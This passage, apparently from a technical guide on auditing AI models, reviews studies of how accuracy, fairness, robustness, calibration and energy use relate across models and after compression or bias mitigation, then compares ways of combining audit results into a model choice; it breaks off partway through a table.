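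## Whether the dimensions rise and fall together across models

A joint audit takes much more work than an accuracy test. If accuracy predicted the other qualities, auditors could rank models by accuracy and skip the other tests. Studies that measured many qualities of the same models have produced findings that seem to conflict. A study of tabular data found no type of model that did well at everything, while a study of image classifiers found that most good qualities improve together. The developers of HELM, a language-model benchmark, dropped its fairness and robustness scores because they followed accuracy so closely.

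### Four types of model on eight datasets

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compared four common types of model for tabular data: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; random forests, which let many decision trees vote; gradient boosting, which builds trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones; and neural networks. The eight datasets ranged from 297 heart patients to about 930,000 mortgage applications. For seven of them, the researchers held back a separate population, such as mortgage applicants in the northeastern states, to test the models under distribution shift.

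Gradient boosting was the most accurate model type on seven datasets and one of the two hardest to fool with adversarial inputs, but LIME's explanations of it were often among the two least faithful. Logistic regression usually had the most faithful explanations but was often less accurate and easier to fool. Some of its advantage in faithfulness probably comes from the test, because LIME explains a prediction with a weighted sum and logistic regression computes its predictions from one.

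The mortgage data show how little accuracy can reveal about fairness. Logistic regression approved Black applicants at 0.25 times the rate of White applicants, and gradient boosting at 0.95 times, compared with 0.91 in the lenders' real decisions. At a ratio of 0.25, a model that approved 94% of White applicants would approve only 23.5% of Black applicants. Lenders approved 85.7% of the Black applicants in the data, so the model would wrongly refuse at least 62% of Black applicants. But only 6.2% of all applicants were Black, so those refusals would lower overall accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. On some other datasets, including one of census incomes, all four types of model were about equally unfair.

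Each run tested explanations on only 50 records and adversarial robustness on only 20, so modest differences on those measures may be due to chance.

The balanced accuracy results have a different problem, because the paper prints a nonstandard formula. It averages the share of positive predictions that are right and the share of negative predictions that are right, instead of the true positive and true negative rates. This can reverse a ranking. The clinic's Model A scores higher than Model B by the standard formula (90% against 78.75%) but lower by the printed one (83.3% against 88.2%). If the researchers' code used the printed formula, their finding that gradient boosting had poor balanced accuracy may not hold.

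### Nine measures of 326 image classifiers

Four types of model are too few to estimate a correlation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy and eight other qualities of 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They divided each robustness score by the model's accuracy on the original photographs, so a score of 0.6 means the model keeps 60% of its accuracy.

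| Quality | What counts as better | Correlation with accuracy | More accurate model is also better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object focus | Losing little accuracy when the background comes from another class | 0.72 | 76% |
| Corruption robustness | Keeping accuracy on damaged photographs | 0.62 | 72% |
| Class balance | Similar accuracy and confidence for every class of image | 0.53 | 68% |
| Adversarial robustness | Keeping accuracy under two standard attacks | 0.44 | 65% |
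| Robustness to new domains | Keeping accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and the like | 0.35 | 62% |
| Shape bias | Deciding by shape more than texture | 0.26 | 59% |
| Calibration | A small calibration error | 0.12 | 54% |
| Size | Few parameters | −0.31 | 40% |

These are rank correlations, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both measures and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Assuming scores roughly follow a bell curve, the last column converts each correlation into the chance that the more accurate of two random models is also better on that measure, where 50% is no better than guessing.

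The direction of the results broadly supports Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that there are only a few trade-offs, but the correlations are too weak for accuracy to replace the other measurements. Accuracy predicts calibration barely better than chance, and more accurate models tend to be larger. With 326 models, even a correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant, so significance is little indication of a strong relationship.

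Adversarial robustness had almost no correlation with corruption robustness (0.01) or robustness to new domains (−0.08), so a model that resists attackers may still fail on blurred photographs. Models with better class balance tended to have larger calibration errors (0.49). More accurate models treated the classes more evenly, but *GF-Score* (2026), a study of 22 image models, reports that models with higher overall robustness had larger differences in robustness between classes. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be about equally accurate on cats and trucks but much easier to fool about cats.

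The correlations also depend on which models a study includes. An earlier study by Liu and others found that adversarial and corruption robustness rise together. Hesse and colleagues found the same in a similar set of models, with a correlation of 0.65, but the correlation disappeared in their full set. The two kinds of robustness were negatively correlated among convolutional networks, an older design, and positively correlated among the newer transformers. A published correlation is therefore a poor guide to models unlike those in the study.

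How researchers measure each quality also matters. When Hesse and colleagues repeated their adversarial test with AutoAttack, the stricter set of attacks described earlier, the new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.64 with the original. The two measures of adversarial robustness were thus less closely correlated than accuracy and object focus were.

The study has three important gaps for a joint audit. It measures fairness across classes of image, such as dogs and lorries, rather than groups of people. It measures computational demands by the number of parameters, which can mislead about energy use, although Hesse and colleagues found it to be closely related to memory and arithmetic operations. They also left out explainability.

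### What changes when only one thing differs

A correlation across hundreds of models mixes the effects of their design, size, training data and training method. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compared groups of models that differed, as far as possible, in only one choice. In this selection of their results, an asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

| Change | Models in each group | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Robustness to new domains | Calibration error | Class balance |
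|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74* | 0.12 → 0.52* | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Self-supervised training first | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84* | 0.16 → 0.24* | 0.58 → 0.73* | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.79 → 0.81* |
| More training data (transformers) | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84* | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027* | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Vision-language model | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74* | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00* | 0.0044 → 0.0337* | 0.79 → 0.90* |
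| B-cos design | 12 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.02* | 0.56 → 0.46* | 0.0033 → 0.0115* | 0.77 → 0.75 |

Accuracy and adversarial robustness rise together across all 326 models, but this correlation can mislead someone who wants to improve a model. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images, lowered accuracy by 8 points while raising the share of accuracy kept under attack from 12% to 52%. The models correctly labelled roughly 38% of attacked images after this training, up from roughly 10%. The positive correlation probably arises because other improvements, such as better training methods, often raise both accuracy and robustness.

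Self-supervised training is one such improvement. The model first learns from images without labels, and developers then train it on labelled ones. This method improved accuracy, class balance and both kinds of robustness in the table, with no significant change in calibration.

Vision-language models, which match images with written labels, did much better on some measures and worse on others. They were as accurate on sketches and silhouettes as on photographs, and their performance was much more even across classes, but their calibration error was nearly eight times as large and they averaged 275 million parameters instead of 152 million. An auditor could have inferred almost none of these differences from their accuracy, which was 7 points lower.

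The study's only evidence on interpretability comes from the B-cos design, which changes a network's calculations to make them easier to interpret. The redesigned models were worse on every measure in the table. Their accuracy fell by only 2 points, which could be due to chance, but their calibration error more than tripled.

Some of the study's corruption results look doubtful, so the table leaves them out. Hesse and colleagues list several sizes of a network called RegNet-Y, all with standard supervised training. Two keep 55% and 57% of their accuracy on damaged photographs, but one between them in size keeps only 2%. A difference in how the middle model was trained or tested seems a more likely explanation than its size. Several other models have similarly low scores, so the correlations with corruption robustness are less certain than the rest.

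### Why HELM dropped fairness and robustness

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which gave 30 language models the same 16 core tests, such as answering questions and summarising news. Until then, published results covered only 17.9% of those tests for the average model. HELM measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Including 26 more specialised tests, the evaluation cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones.

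Accuracy, robustness and fairness were extremely strongly correlated, but the other metrics were harder to predict. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a test of science questions, with a correlation above 0.8, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was above 0.85. Efficiency was only weakly related to accuracy across all the models, although within a family the larger models were more accurate and less efficient.

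HELM's bias score measures, among other things, how unevenly a model mentions men and women in the text it generates. Models with better fairness scores tended to do worse on it, with an average correlation above 0.5. Two people who each looked at only one of these scores could easily reach opposite conclusions about which models treat people fairly.

*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, December 2023) is a cheaper version of HELM that tests only capabilities and leaves safety to a separate benchmark. It omits robustness and fairness because HELM's simple metrics for them were well correlated with accuracy. It also omits calibration, because outsiders could not get the probabilities needed to calculate it for many newer models. Calibration was one of the metrics that accuracy predicted least reliably, so dropping it probably removed more information than dropping the other two.

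HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will get no new evaluations, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers still maintain the software, so auditors can run its tests themselves. Many of the tests depend on outside services that may change, so auditors should first check that the tests still work.

### Metrics that contain accuracy

HELM's strong correlations follow largely from its definitions. To measure robustness, Liang and colleagues made altered versions of each question, for example with misspellings, and gave the model credit only if it answered every version correctly. The original question always counts as one of the versions. For a test with right and wrong answers, this means

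robustness = accuracy − share of questions that the model gets right only in their original form

A model with 50% accuracy can therefore never score above 50% for robustness, however little the misspellings affect it.

The main fairness score works the same way, except that the changes involve dialect, names or words for men and women. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in standard English, and 80 of those in African American English as well. Another answers 60 correctly in standard English, and 58 of those in African American English as well. The first scores 80% and the second 58%, even though the first lost 10 correct answers when the dialect changed and the second lost only 2. The score is useful because a speaker of the dialect would get more right answers from the first model, but it doesn't measure the gap between groups.

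Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations depend partly on how they chose to measure robustness and fairness. Where HELM had data on real groups, they also compared the groups directly and found fairly consistent gaps. The main pattern had exceptions. A Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion parameters was the third most accurate on a test of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the questions were altered.

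Calibration scores can also depend on accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) analyses two models that match in how they express confidence, both when they are right and when they are wrong, but differ in how often they are right. Suppose both average 90% confidence in right answers and 70% in wrong ones. If the first is right 90% of the time, its average confidence is 88%, only 2 points below its accuracy. If the second is right 60% of the time, its average confidence is 82%, 22 points above its accuracy. The second model's confidence is more misleading to a user, but the difference in the scores doesn't show that it is worse at recognising its own mistakes.

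Hesse and colleagues reduced this problem for robustness by dividing by accuracy, which is probably one reason their correlations are weaker than HELM's. But a ratio can favour the less accurate model, as it did with Models X and Y.

### Why finalists need the full set of tests

A correlation also depends on how widely the models range in accuracy. Suppose robustness equals accuracy minus a loss, as in HELM, and the size of the loss is unrelated to accuracy. If accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 points and the loss with one of 3 points, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is

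15 / √(15² + 3²) ≈ 0.98

Now suppose that an auditor keeps only models of similar accuracy, so that its standard deviation falls to 1 point while the loss varies as before. The correlation falls to

1 / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32

Accuracy becomes a weaker predictor of robustness when the models compared have similar accuracy, even though their responses to altered questions haven't changed. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it explains how a metric can seem redundant on a leaderboard and still matter to someone choosing between the last few candidates. Auditors who compare only models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, as suggested earlier, deliberately remove most of the variation that made accuracy a useful predictor.

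The image classifiers include plenty of real examples. These four all have an accuracy of 83%, and their developers trained them on the same set of labelled photographs:

| | EfficientNet-B4 | ConvNeXt-T | ResNeXt-101 | XCiT-L24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to new domains | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
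| Calibration error | 0.0132 | 0.0077 | 0.0196 | 0.0037 |
| Class balance | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Parameters, millions | 19 | 29 | 84 | 189 |

XCiT-L24 has the smallest calibration error but ten times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B4. ResNeXt-101 is the hardest to fool and performs most evenly across classes, but its calibration error is five times that of XCiT-L24. A buyer who needs trustworthy probabilities would choose differently from one who needs a model that fits on a phone, and neither can use accuracy to choose. The table also shows why Singh and colleagues found no overall winner, even though most qualities improve together across a much larger and more varied set of models.

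The studies therefore support using accuracy to shorten a long list of models, if the cutoff is the lowest accuracy acceptable for the task. A cutoff just below the best candidate would exclude most adversarially trained image models, which a buyer worried about attackers may want. Auditors can then run the full set of tests on the remaining models. If a metric takes a lot of resources to measure, they can first check on a few finalists how much it still varies after accounting for accuracy, as Ginjala and colleagues did for speech recognition. A metric that hardly varies beyond its measurement error won't help them choose between the finalists.

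They may still need that metric to decide whether any finalist is good enough. Suppose the share of ill patients that each model on the clinic's shortlist flags is 10 percentage points lower on samples from the second laboratory than on samples from the first. The models rank the same at both laboratories, so the correlation is perfect, but every model's drop exceeds the clinic's 3-point limit.

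## What compression, bias mitigation and adversarial training do to the other dimensions

A developer who shrinks a model to fit on a phone, or retrains it to treat groups more equally, needs to know how that change affects the model's other properties. Comparing published models can't isolate the effect because, like the image classifiers in the previous section, they also differ in size, design and training data.

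In a before-and-after experiment, researchers might quantize a model and run both versions on the same cases. The original training, the design and the test questions then can't explain a difference between the versions. Using the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and its compressed version gets 870. If each version were tested on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the 3-point drop would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points. If both were tested on the same set, and compression turned 40 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the margin would be about 1.4 points.

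When a change involves retraining, its measured effects also depend on the random seed. Researchers can account for this by making the change under several seeds and comparing the model before and after for each seed.

### Why small groups can lose first

Compression can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged and still add many errors on a small set of under-represented examples. Sara Hooker and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2019 and 2020 with experiments on image models, and Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) summarise the finding in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*. If a group makes up 2% of the test cases and its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points.

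Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, and most methods judge this on a sample of typical inputs. The common method Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the signals that reach it in the sample, then removes the weights with the lowest products. A weight that helps only with a rare accent gets little signal, so Wanda is likely to remove it. Quantization shifts all the scores slightly, which can change the predictions for cases close to the decision boundary. More predictions therefore change in groups with many such cases. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cuong Tran and others that traced unequal losses from pruning partly to this closeness to the boundary.

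Compression doesn't always harm rare cases more, though. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three language models with 11 methods and tested them on famous and obscure facts. The compressed models were still most accurate on the famous facts, but on the main test they had lost a larger share of those than of the obscure ones. One possible reason is that some right answers about obscure facts were lucky guesses, which compression doesn't take away.

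Accuracy also did not show how many answers had changed. Under mild compression, 22% to 35% of the previously right answers became wrong, but accuracy stayed nearly level, so other answers must have become right. The models' median confidence in the new mistakes was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

Opposite changes can cancel out in a bias score too. WinoBias tests whether a model links occupations to men or women according to stereotype. When Wu and colleagues used one method to reduce the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits, the model's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points on the male examples and fell by about 4 on the female ones, while the overall score barely changed. Pruning 15% of the model by removing layers shifted the two preferences by about +7 and −9 points. The study's most extreme figures are less certain. For the word "secretary", one pruned model's score fell by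 53.1 points, but the 95% interval for that drop runs from 14.1 to 77.7, and this was the worst result among many subgroups.

### Speech models and three kinds of compression

Kolluri and colleagues built speech recognisers from OpenAI's Whisper, which processes the sound, and a language model, which writes the text. They removed Whisper's top layers two at a time and retrained the small component that connects the two parts. These are the word error rates (errors per 100 words) for the largest version:

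| Layers removed, of 32 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 21.6 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 37.6 |
| Black speakers | 27.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 | 51.0 |
| Asian speakers | 13.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 26.5 |
| Black–Asian gap | 13.5 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Black–Asian ratio | 1.99 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 1.92 |

The paper's main result comes from the first step, where the total improved but Black speakers' errors rose by 0.9 points. That rise was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the test covers only uncertainty from the choice of recordings, and the experiment used one random seed. In the speech study described earlier, changing only the seed moved the error rate for Black speakers by up to 4.68 points, so this rise may be due to chance.

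The gap had grown by 11 points by the last step, which is much harder to dismiss. Even then, the error ratio fell slightly because everyone's errors had grown so much. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, the error ratio between South Asian and American accents barely changed (1.42 to 1.39).

In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) pruned and quantized finished models without retraining them, which largely avoided the seed problem. Pruning half the weights of the largest Whisper model raised the error rate by 7.89 points for Black speakers and by 0.43 for Asian speakers. If each error takes five seconds to correct, the gap between the two groups grew from 30 to 64 seconds of correction time per minute of speech. In the smallest Whisper models, pruning narrowed the ratio between groups because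 it hurt the best-served speakers proportionally more.

Quantization to 8 bits was nearly harmless, with significant changes in only 7 of 427 comparisons. At 4 bits, the largest model also held up fairly well, but the smallest produced more runaway transcripts, which repeat phrases or go on far too long. In 66 recordings of speakers with a Kanuri accent, from West Africa, the number of runaway transcripts rose from 3 (4.55%) to 20 (30.30%).

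Distillation narrowed the ratio between the worst- and best-served groups in 21 of 27 comparisons. It also raised the overall error rate in all 27, so the narrower ratio is a poor reason to prefer the distilled model.

When Ginjala and colleagues ranked the models by that ratio, compression almost never changed the order. An audit at full precision can therefore help to shortlist speech models, but it can't show that the compressed version meets a pass mark.

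### A distilled classifier, and advice that stops working

In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (Dey and Kumar, 2026), a model with 8,546 parameters learned to imitate one with 53.2 million. It kept 99.5% of the larger model's accuracy on census data relabelled as loan decisions. The error-rate gap between men and women shrank from 9.3 to 8.0 points, but the gap between racial groups grew from 43.1 to 49.0.

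The rise in the true positive rate for Black applicants, from 0.474 to 0.632, is weaker evidence than it looks because changed predictions for three people might account for all of it. The two rates match 9 and 12 people out of 19, and 19 is a plausible group size in a test set of 2,000. Dey and Kumar also used a single seed.

Compression can also invalidate advice that a lender has already given rejected applicants about what to change, such as paying off one credit card, to get a different decision. Such advice is called recourse. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) computed recourse on full-precision models and tested it on 4-bit versions. On the census data, one standard compression method reduced accuracy only from 85.8% to 85.6%, but 16.3% of the recommended changes no longer produced the promised decision. The smallest change that would work also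 became about 22% larger on average.

Quantization can invalidate recourse advice because good advice requires only the smallest change that works, which leaves the applicant just past the decision boundary. Suppose an applicant who has followed the advice scores 2.10 for approval and 2.00 for refusal. If quantization can move each score by up to 0.06, approval may drop to 2.04 and refusal rise to 2.06, and the lender refuses the applicant again. The advice is certain to still work only if the gap between the two scores is more than twice the largest shift.

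Yahyati and colleagues trained the quantized model to keep the old advice valid, which cut the failures on the census data to 6.1%. A lender that hasn't yet advised anyone can more simply compute the advice on the model it will use.

### When a cheaper audit changes the findings

Testers can also save resources during the audit itself by compressing the model or shortening the test. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, a paper from Canada's Vector Institute and the source of the 8-bit energy figures mentioned earlier, examines both methods. It covers six settings, with three models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemma 4 12B) each tested on 2,000 questions from the bias test BBQ and 1,998 from BBQ-V, a version with images.

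The baseline ran the full test at 16 bits, one question at a time. The team compared it with six cheaper conditions, five of which are in this table:

| Condition | Change in accuracy, points | Energy, baseline = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | −0.35 to +0.25 | 0.22 to 1.15 |
| 8-bit | −0.75 to +0.40 | 1.79 to 4.26 |
| 4-bit | −7.05 to +1.10 | 0.83 to 1.14 |
| Half the questions | −0.32 to +1.28 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
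| Half the questions, larger batches | −1.13 to +0.70 | 0.12 to 0.58 |

The remaining condition used 8-bit weights and only half the questions, yet its energy use ranged from 0.93 to 2.12 times the baseline, depending on the setting. The team tested only one type of graphics processor and one quantization library, so 8-bit models might use less energy on other set-ups.

Quantization to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 2.40 to 7.05 points in five of the six settings, but overall accuracy does not show which kinds of question were affected. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", the two Qwen models lost 9.10 and 7.20 points, while their accuracy on the other questions changed by only +0.20 and −1.20. Gemma gained 0.30 points on the ambiguous questions and lost 14.40 on the rest.

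Another language model read Gemma's reasoning on BBQ and scored it for bias, and this score was also better at 4 bits than in any other condition. The model had become much worse at using the evidence it was given, but someone who looked only at the bias score would conclude that quantization had made it fairer.

Shortening the test was the most predictable way to save energy, but the results then depended on which questions remained. The team drew five subsets half the size of the full test and five about an eighth of its size. In all 18 comparisons, scores varied more among the smaller subsets than among the half-size ones. For Qwen3-VL on BBQ-V, the standard deviation in accuracy rose from 0.82 to 2.91 points.

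Subsets of a test can give similar scores that are all wrong. Gemma scored 91.80% on the full BBQ test but averaged 93.08% on the five half-size subsets, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. The subsets overlap heavily, so they shared the same error. With a pass mark of 93%, the model would fail the full test but, on average, pass the half-size one. Results by group are less reliable still, because an eighth of BBQ has only about 23 questions per category, and an accuracy of 90% on 23 questions is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

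The savings are worthwhile when developers test a model every day. They are small for a final audit, because even the baseline run that used the most energy took only 0.753 kWh. A fixed subset makes sense for routine checks, and the full test for any result that people will rely on.

### Side effects of bias mitigation

Developers can try to reduce bias before, during or after training. Reweighing, which is done before training, changes how much each record counts. Suppose a bank's records cover 600 men, of whom it approved 300, and 400 women, of whom it approved 100. The overall approval rate is 40%, so if approval had nothing to do with sex, the bank would have approved 240 men and 160 women. Reweighing therefore counts each approved man as 240/300 = 0.8 people and each approved woman as 160/100 = 1.6. Refused men count as 1.2 and refused women as 0.8. The bank then trains its model on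 the weighted data, in which both groups have a 40% approval rate.

A threshold change gives each group its own cutoff without changing the model. It needs no retraining and almost no extra computing, but the bank has to know each applicant's group, and the law may forbid using that information. A new cutoff can also make decisions less robust if more applicants score close to it. For example, a typing error might be enough to change the decision for 6% of applicants under the new cutoff, compared with 2% under the old one.

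Mitigating bias can reduce accuracy very little. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) cites a 2021 study of public policy by Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani, who adjusted selections after training and found the trade-off negligible. That is plausible when a programme has a fixed number of places. Replacing ten people whose chance of needing help is 51% with ten whose chance is 49% loses 0.2 correct selections on average. The loss grows if closing the gap between groups means selecting people much further down the list.

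*Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability* (De Martino, Voria and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,360 experiments with six bias mitigation methods, including reweighing, on four datasets, considering several protected traits at once. Mitigation generally lowered accuracy and increased training time and storage. Exponentiated gradient reduction improved fairness most, but was among the methods that used much more energy. Two methods sometimes made fairness worse.

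*Different Horses for Different Courses* reports that most mitigation methods do about equally well once developers tune their settings, so a method can rank higher because of how researchers set up the comparison. It therefore makes sense to tune a method that needs few resources before trying one that needs more.

Fixing one fairness measure can also reverse another. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict high incomes from census data in three ways, using three seeds. Their standard model learned from ordinary records, while an adversarial one learned from records with slightly altered numbers. The last version added a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The small neural network gave these results:

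| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, normal data | 78.3% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, under attack | 62.8% | 74.2% | 71.1% |
| Men's selection rate minus women's | 18.6 points | 18.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Men's true positive rate minus women's | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | −8.7 points |

The limit nearly halved the difference in selection rates. It lowered balanced accuracy by about 3 points both with and without an attack, so the model became less accurate but no easier to fool. However, among high earners, it turned men's 8.7-point advantage in true positive rate into an equally large advantage for women. Men's rate fell by 11.2 points and women's rose by 6.2, so the smaller difference in selection rates came mostly from treating men worse.

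This experiment also shows the value of comparing results within seeds. The true-positive gap varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 points, both before and after the limit, but the change within each seed was 17.4 points with a standard deviation of only 0.6. The causal effect is therefore clear, even though the final gap is uncertain. The study covers a single dataset, and its attack could alter only six numerical columns, so real attackers might do better or worse.

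### Why adversarial training helps some classes more

Adversarial training trains a model to keep its answer when an attacker changes the input slightly. This is harder for a class whose examples vary a lot or resemble those of another class. For example, a model might use one measurement to distinguish two equally common classes. Class A's values average −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and Class B's average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The model labels everything below a cutoff as A, and an attacker can shift any value by 1.

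| | Most accurate cutoff (−0.78) | Most robust cutoff (−0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| Class A errors, no attack | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Class B errors, no attack | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Class A errors, under attack | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Class B errors, under attack | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| Average errors, no attack | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Average errors, under attack | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The robust cutoff improves average accuracy under attack, which is all that ordinary adversarial training optimizes. It does this by moving away from the compact class, where a small shift prevents many errors. However, accuracy on class B falls even under attack.

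*GF-Score* cites a 2021 study by Benz and others in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 points between classes of image. *FERD* (2025), which credits Xu and others with pioneering work on such differences in 2021, calls them inevitable. That seems too strong, because if both classes in the example had the same spread, the most accurate cutoff would already be the most robust one. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several methods that give difficult classes more weight or adjust the strength of the training attacks for each class.

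The evidence on how adversarial training affects protected groups is mixed. In the census experiment, it left the gap in selection rates on normal data almost unchanged and prevented most of the widening that an attack caused in the standard model. But with logistic regression, a simpler model, it increased the gap in true-positive rates on normal data from 12.2 to 17.3 points. Rivas and Frank also cite a 2021 study, co-authored by Rivas, in which adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness on the same census data.

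Researchers also disagree about whether making a model more robust must make it less accurate. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8 points in Hesse and colleagues' comparison of image models, and it lowered the census models' balanced accuracy by 0.7 and 2.4 points. In the two-class example, no single cutoff is best for both accuracy and robustness, because the classes overlap once the attacker can move them.

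But many real attacks are too small to turn one kind of object into another, and people still label the altered photographs correctly. A model should therefore be able to be both accurate and robust on such tasks. Work by Aditi Raghunathan and others, cited by Bosri and colleagues, found that extra unlabelled data can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and self-supervised training improved both in Hesse and colleagues' study. The trade-off seems to result more from the limits of current data and methods than from a law. An auditor should still expect to find it in a model that has just been adversarially trained.

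### What to test again after a change

An old result remains valid only if the change couldn't have affected what the auditors measured. For the changes in this section, that gives the following rule:

| Change | Test again | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, pruning or distillation | Every dimension, including results by group, explanations and recourse | Nothing that a pass mark depends on |
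| Reweighing, adversarial training or other retraining | Every dimension, with several seeds if possible, and robustness by class and group | Energy per prediction, if the model's size and the length of its outputs stay the same |
| New decision threshold | Error and selection rates by group, decisions on damaged or attacked inputs, and recourse | Calibration of the scores, explanations of the scores, and energy |
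| New batch size, software or hardware | Time and energy, and predictions on stored cases | The other results, if scores and predictions match |
| Shorter test | Final results, on the full test | Fixed subsets for routine checks |

Auditors who stored every score can calculate how a new threshold affects results on ordinary and corrupted inputs without rerunning the model. They still need to repeat adversarial attacks, because the new threshold changes the decision boundary that an attack has to cross.

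For any other change, a quick first step is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the predictions that differ in each group. If 4 of 200 women get a different prediction, accuracy for women on that test can't have changed by more than 2 points. But if all four are among the 40 who are ill, the share of ill women flagged may have changed by up to 10 points, twice the gap the clinic allows between women and men.

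## Combining the results into a choice of model

When the tests are finished, the clinic has figures for every candidate but can install only one model. Suppose four finalists all met the marks for response time and explanations, and got these other results:

| | Pass mark | Model K | Model L | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | At least 80% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 83% |
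| Gap between women and men, points | At most 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Drop at the second laboratory, points | At most 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Watt-hours per 1,000 patients | At most 100 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

There are four common ways to get from such a table to a decision:

| Method | What the clinic does | What it assumes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table read by people | Discusses the figures and chooses | Readers weigh the figures consistently | A short list and a dispute about values |
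| Minimum requirements, then ranking | Drops models that miss a mark and ranks the rest on one metric | Strength elsewhere can't make up for a miss | Legal or safety limits |
| Pareto front | Drops models that another one beats | Only that everyone agrees which direction is better | Shortlisting before anyone has set weights |
| Composite score | Scales, weights and adds the metrics | Any loss has a price in some other metric | Many candidates and agreed weights |

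The methods lead to different choices among these four models. If the clinic drops M, which fails the fairness threshold, and picks the remaining model that flags the largest number of ill patients, it chooses K. If it picks the remaining model that uses the least energy, it chooses L. Keeping every model on the Pareto front rules out only N, because L beats N on every row.

To calculate a composite score, the clinic might rescale each row so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average each model's scores. L comes first with 0.66, ahead of M (0.60), K (0.50) and N (0.38). If the share of ill patients flagged counts double, M comes first with 0.68, although its gap between women and men is nearly twice the limit.

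### Reading the table and setting requirements

Teams that choose a model by discussing the table can consider all the information in it, but nobody has to say how much a one-point gain in fairness matters relative to the other measures. As a result, the lenders that Black and colleagues studied had a new argument over nearly every model.

Setting minimum requirements settles part of that argument in advance. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this for search systems. An organisation can set a limit on cost or response time and rank the eligible systems by accuracy, or set a minimum accuracy and rank the eligible systems by cost. Requirements suit any dimension where a failure is unacceptable however good the other results are, such as discrimination beyond a legal limit or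 an agent's rare but disastrous failures, which an average score would hide.

The drawback of using limits is that a small change in one can change the choice of model. In one test, a limit of $8.00 per million searches led to the choice of BT-SPLADE-L, which has an accuracy score of 38.0. Raising the limit to $8.50 changed the choice to ColBERTv2-S, which scores 39.4 and costs $8.19. Anyone setting a limit should therefore check which candidates fall just on either side of it, and have a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on which candidates those are. Limits also give no credit to a model for beating them comfortably.

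### The Pareto front

One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other candidate dominates.

In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open language models on medical exam questions, each as released and after further training ("tuned"), making 26 candidates. Nine are on the front for accuracy and energy use. The table shows eight of the 26, with a distance score explained below.

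| Model | Accuracy | Energy for the tests, kWh | On the front | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.7% | 0.012 | Yes | 0.718 |
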